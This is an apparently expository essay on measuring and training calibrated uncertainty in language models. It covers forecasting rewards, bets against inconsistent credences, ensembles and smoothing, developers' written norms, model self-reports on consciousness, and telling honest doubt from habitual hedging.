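Other researchers train models to gather and use evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search the web during training and report a 30–40% improvement in calibration. The model's Brier score of 0.254 beat Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but always answering 50% would have scored better, at 0.25. *AlphaBet* (2026) rewards forecasts of the same event at several dates, as news comes in. This is closer to what correcting dogmatism requires, because the reward then depends on how the model revises its credence.

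### Training on conjectures settled in 2026

Mathematics could now supply outcomes too. Developers could use the conjectures settled in 2026 to train, as well as test, a model whose data predates their resolution, rewarding its credences with a proper score. One difficulty is that there are few such conjectures. *OEIS Open* and the random sample that Jenne and colleagues drew together contain fewer than 300 claimed resolutions, and some of these rest on careless wording or unchecked proofs. Each of the three forecasting experiments in the table above used more than 5,000 training questions.

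Strong solvers could produce more. After a second round of filtering, Jenne and colleagues still had 1,924 apparently open conjectures. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model on answers that arrive late. It stores each prediction with the reasoning that led to it, then calculates the reward and updates the model after the event. A developer could keep a queue of conjectures in the same way, though some might never be settled. Each new model would need its own list because, as Adamczewski and Bloom warn, a proof may enter the training data of later models.

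More data wouldn't remove the bias towards conjectures that are easy to settle. Suppose again that 70% of a collection is true, and that a solver proves 25% of the true conjectures and refutes 80% of the false ones. Training with a proper score then leads the model to give a conjecture a 42% probability of being true, because that is the share of truths among the settled conjectures. But 90% of the conjectures still open are true, so even if the training worked perfectly, the model would be far too doubtful about the questions the training was meant for.

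Weighting can correct this if the developer knows the solver's success rates. Counting each proved conjecture four times (1/0.25) and each refuted one 1.25 times (1/0.8) restores the 70%. But the developer would have to estimate separate rates for true and false claims, which is impossible while most of them remain open. *OEIS Open* reports solve rates by conjecture age and citations, which helps to show which conjectures are hard but not how many of the unsolved ones are true. For a claim like the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which people could realistically refute but not prove, the training set would contain only refutations, and no weighting could make up for the missing proofs.

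Forecasting has a milder form of the same problem. If a question about whether something will happen before 2030 already has an answer in 2026, the answer is usually yes. Turtel and colleagues therefore restricted their test to questions originally due to close by the time they collected the data. Conjectures have no closing date, but a developer could ask about finite versions of them. For example, the model could give its credence that a newly proposed pattern holds for every number up to a billion, and a computer could then check, so every question would get an answer whether the pattern holds or not. However, the model would be learning about finite runs, and a pattern can hold for a long run and still fail later, as the Pólya conjecture did after more than 900 million cases.

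### Betting against inconsistent credences

A developer can check whether a model's credences are consistent with one another without knowing the outcomes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) treat credences as prices and calculate the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading at those prices. Logical inductors use a similar idea, but the betting continues forever.

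SETH implies the ordinary exponential time hypothesis (ETH), so ETH must be at least as probable. Suppose that before October 2026 a model assigned a probability of 0.5 to SETH and 0.4 to ETH, and traded shares at matching prices, with each share paying $1 if its hypothesis is true. A bettor could sell the model a share of SETH for 50 cents, buy a share of ETH from it for 40 cents, and keep the 10-cent difference.

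| Outcome | Bettor collects on ETH | Bettor pays on SETH | Profit, including the 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| ETH true, SETH false | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| Both false | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

The remaining combination, SETH true and ETH false, is impossible. The model therefore loses at least 10 cents whatever mathematicians discover.

The guaranteed profit depends on how much the bettor may trade. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, allow one share in total, so here the bettor would trade half a share of each and gain 5 cents. That is also the smallest change that would repair the credences, since moving each by 0.05 brings both to 0.45. Paleka and colleagues instead imagine a market whose prices move as the bettor trades, with payments based on the log score. If the model gives SETH a credence a that is higher than its credence b in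 ETH, the guaranteed profit is:

−2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

For 0.5 and 0.4 this is 0.0102, just above the 0.01 at which they count a check as failed. The measure is more sensitive near certainty. Giving SETH 99.99% and ETH 99% costs about 80 times as much as giving them 51% and 50%, though the gaps are almost the same size. (Even so, it would narrowly pass.)

Models often fail these tests. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, failed 27% of the implication checks and 58% of the checks that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, several of them from 2026, about the next day's stock returns. The average guaranteed profit per share from betting against a model ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when the question included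 irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Almost all its inconsistency disappeared when it saw all 14 related questions at once.

More consistent models also tend to be more accurate. In the stock study, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found a similarly strong relationship for some consistency checks, but no relationship or a negative one for others. Part of the relationship is probably because more capable models tend to do better on both.

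These checks can't detect dogmatism, which Andrews and Sarkar call "perfectly coherent". A model that gave both ETH and SETH a probability of 1 would have passed, and so would one that gave both 0.5. After OpenAI's algorithm refuted both hypotheses, the inconsistent model's Brier scores were 0.16 and 0.25, while the consistent but certain model scored 1 on each.

Consistency is more useful when it connects an open claim to a settled one. If ETH is refuted, a model that accepts the refutation must give probability 0 to SETH and to every other claim that implies ETH. Each new theorem therefore settles some claims that nobody tested directly, and a developer can check whether the model has revised its probabilities for all of them.

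### Training for consistency

Rewarding consistency alone is likely to produce one of two easy solutions, certainty or constant doubt. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* describes four runs in which a small model lost reward whenever a bettor could profit from its answers. In two of the runs, the model became more consistent by sacrificing accuracy. It either answered 0.5 to everything or gave extreme credences that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

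Adding a Brier penalty on facts with known answers made the training much more reliable. Eight of ten new runs met the stability standard set in advance, and accuracy on unfamiliar facts averaged 85%, compared with 83% without the bettor. But one of four runs with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed, and even before training, that model was almost perfectly consistent and almost totally confident on many items.

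The bettor corrects a fault that training on more text wouldn't. Suppose 60% of writers assert a conjecture in formal prose, but only 40% do in casual prose, and the rest deny it. A perfect predictor of text gives the conjecture a probability of 60% when the question is formal and 40% when it is casual. A bettor can then buy a $1 bet on the conjecture for 40 cents and sell it for 60, a guaranteed profit of 20 cents, even though the predictor is right about what people write.

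Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a training penalty based on the same kind of bet, and notes that training on forecasting outcomes can improve consistency without targeting it. Chandak and colleagues found such an improvement in their forecaster, though they report it as 44% in the main text and 15% in the appendix.

Moving inconsistent credences to the nearest consistent ones improves their total Brier score whatever the outcome, but it can worsen the score for the one that matters. In the example, if both hypotheses are false, moving both credences to 0.45 improves the total from 0.41 to 0.405 but worsens the score for ETH alone from 0.16 to about 0.20. This may help explain why Paleka and colleagues found that automatic repairs of this sort didn't reliably make forecasts more accurate.

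Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, get better results by using the reasoning behind the forecasts. They generate related questions, have GPT-5.1 forecast each one separately, and train a smaller model to read all the arguments and reconcile the probabilities. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced inconsistency by more than 80%. Without the written reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. When they asked an untrained model to reconcile the forecasts, it made them perfectly consistent but worsened the Brier score by 4%. The successful method still needed real outcomes for the original questions, so it doesn't remove the need for settled conjectures.

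### Ensembles and deliberate spread

Averaging several answers can moderate a credence that one answer overstates. If each answer's error has a part S that they all share and an independent part with variance V, the average of K answers has an expected squared error of:

S² + V/K

More answers reduce only the second term, so asking one model repeatedly doesn't correct a mistake that it makes every time. In *Future-as-Label*, taking the median of seven answers from the untrained model slightly improved its Brier score on Metaculus questions, from 0.247 to 0.239, but raised its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.229. Andrews and Sarkar found that 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five attempts, so averaging could change few of them. Ten runs helped more in the experiment by Yuan, Alur and colleagues, improving the Brier score by 6.6%, perhaps because the forecaster searched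 for news.

Combining different models should help more if their errors differ. Five models trained on the writing of the same confident experts may all assign an answer 99% probability without providing five independent pieces of evidence. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* suggests combining models trained with different rewards, because some had less bias and others less random noise, but it does not test this.

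The method of averaging an ensemble's probabilities matters when they are near certainty. If four models assign a claim 99.99% and a fifth assigns it 90%, the ordinary average is 98.0%, while averaging their log odds gives 99.96%. If one model assigns exactly 100% and none assigns 0%, the log-odds average is also 100% whatever the other probabilities are, so a single dogmatic model makes the whole ensemble dogmatic.

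Trainers can also push a single model toward less extreme answers. Label smoothing, a common technique for training classifiers, replaces the targets of 1 and 0 with less extreme values. With 10% smoothing on a yes-or-no question, the targets become 0.95 and 0.05. Under the log score, a model with credence q then does best by reporting 0.9q + 0.05. An entropy bonus instead rewards the model for giving answers with higher entropy. For a report of x, the entropy is −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x), which is highest at 50%. The last column below uses a log-score reward plus 0.1 times this entropy.

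| Actual credence | Best report with 10% label smoothing | Best report with an entropy bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 86% | 87.9% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 98.3% |
| 100% | 95% | 99.995% |

Label smoothing caps the model's reported probabilities at 95%, even for 1 + 1 = 2. The entropy bonus is milder and keeps reports just short of certainty, as Cromwell's rule recommends. But neither gives the model new information about which of its beliefs are poorly supported. Both preserve the order of the credences, and anyone who knew the formula could recover the original values.

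Entropy bonuses usually apply to the model's choice of words, and Turtel and colleagues included a small one of this kind. It helps training by encouraging the model to try different ways of reasoning, but varied wording isn't the same as doubt about the claim. To test if spread tracks uncertainty, a developer would have to check whether it is wider on the questions the model gets wrong.

### Written norms

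Developers also write documents about how their models should behave, including how to express uncertainty. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls its Model Spec "our formal framework for model behavior". The February 2025 edition includes the rule "Express uncertainty", according to the list in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This rule is a guideline, a default that is easier to override than a rule such as "Do not lie". In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for "calibrated uncertainty" based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official bodies. It also asks Claude not to convey more or less confidence than it has.

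Unlike scoring rules, norms like these apply even to questions that will never have outcomes, but they are much less precise. The first edition of the Model Spec, in 2024, ranked responses from best to worst as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. The order alone doesn't determine when to hedge. If the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points, a model with credence q in its answer expects 4q − 2 points from answering confidently and 2q − 1 from hedging. Answering confidently is then best whenever q is above one half, and hedging is never best. If a confident wrong answer is worth −10 points instead, hedging is better than answering confidently until q reaches 90%.

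A grader also has to judge whether the model followed the norm, which for a conjecture means deciding how much confidence the evidence supports. The grader, whether human or model, may have learned the same mistaken opinion as the model being trained. Training would then reinforce the mistake while appearing to enforce calibration.

### When developers choose the answer

Whether language models are conscious is an open question with no agreed test, so developers can't check a model's answer about itself against a known result. They still influence that answer. They could train a model to say that it is conscious, that it isn't, or that the question is unsettled, and the training could succeed in each case whether or not the model is conscious.

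A 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec told the company's models not to claim confidently that they have subjective experience or that they lack it. Anthropic's constitution says that the company could train Claude to deny confidently that it has moral status, but that the evidence doesn't support such confidence. Both companies chose uncertainty, which seems right given how much experts disagree.

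Training a model to give a particular answer about whether it is conscious makes that answer useless as evidence. If a conscious model and an unconscious one would both give the trained answer 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, and hearing the answer shouldn't change anyone's credence. This is true whether the model is trained to express uncertainty or to deny that it is conscious. Leaving the subject out of post-training wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the model would still have learned to talk about inner experience from text written by conscious people. For these reasons, Anthropic's constitution doesn't treat Claude's reports as evidence about whether Claude is conscious.

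Nobody has settled whether AI models are conscious, but a person who accepts this could still put the probability at 1% or 60%. A model trained to deny with complete certainty that it is conscious would be dogmatic. One trained to say that the question is open would mislead people less, but its uncertainty would be just as fixed if no argument or discovery ever changed its reply.

### Telling honest doubt from hedging

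Training against false certainty can make a model express too much doubt about settled questions. A model that says smoking "may" cause lung cancer, or that experts disagree about evolution, avoids confident errors but misleads people about the evidence. Proper scoring rules penalize this where outcomes are known. If 99% of a set of claims are true and a model gives each a probability of 70%, its average log loss is 0.37, compared with 0.06 if it gives each 99%.

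For open questions, a developer could compare the model's answers on three groups of similarly worded claims: well-supported claims, open ones, and claims about invented people or places, for which the model has no evidence. Honest doubt should vary between the groups, whereas a model that hedges out of habit would answer all three in much the same way. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* made part of this comparison, between real and fictional subjects, using a measure that is 0 for a credence of 50% and 1 for complete certainty. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, scored 0.34 to 0.48 higher on real subjects than on fictional ones, so it was less confident where it had no evidence. Qwen2.5-7B scored close to 1 almost everywhere, a sign of indiscriminate confidence. A model that hedged on everything would score close to 0 on both real and fictional subjects.

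The next step is to supply evidence. If a model is unsure about a conjecture and then receives a computer-checked proof whose statement has been carefully verified, its credence should rise almost to certainty. If it still replies that "more research is needed", its earlier uncertainty was hedging. The developer should also supply weak or irrelevant evidence to identify models that are merely agreeable and become confident after reading anything.

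Bets can reveal that a model is more confident than its words suggest. Suppose a model calls P ≠ NP "very uncertain" but accepts a bet that wins one point if the claim is true and loses 99 if it is false. If it is trying to maximize its points, it is acting as though its credence were above 99%. That confidence may be reasonable, since there is a good case for near-certainty about P ≠ NP, but then the model should state it and add that nobody has a proof.
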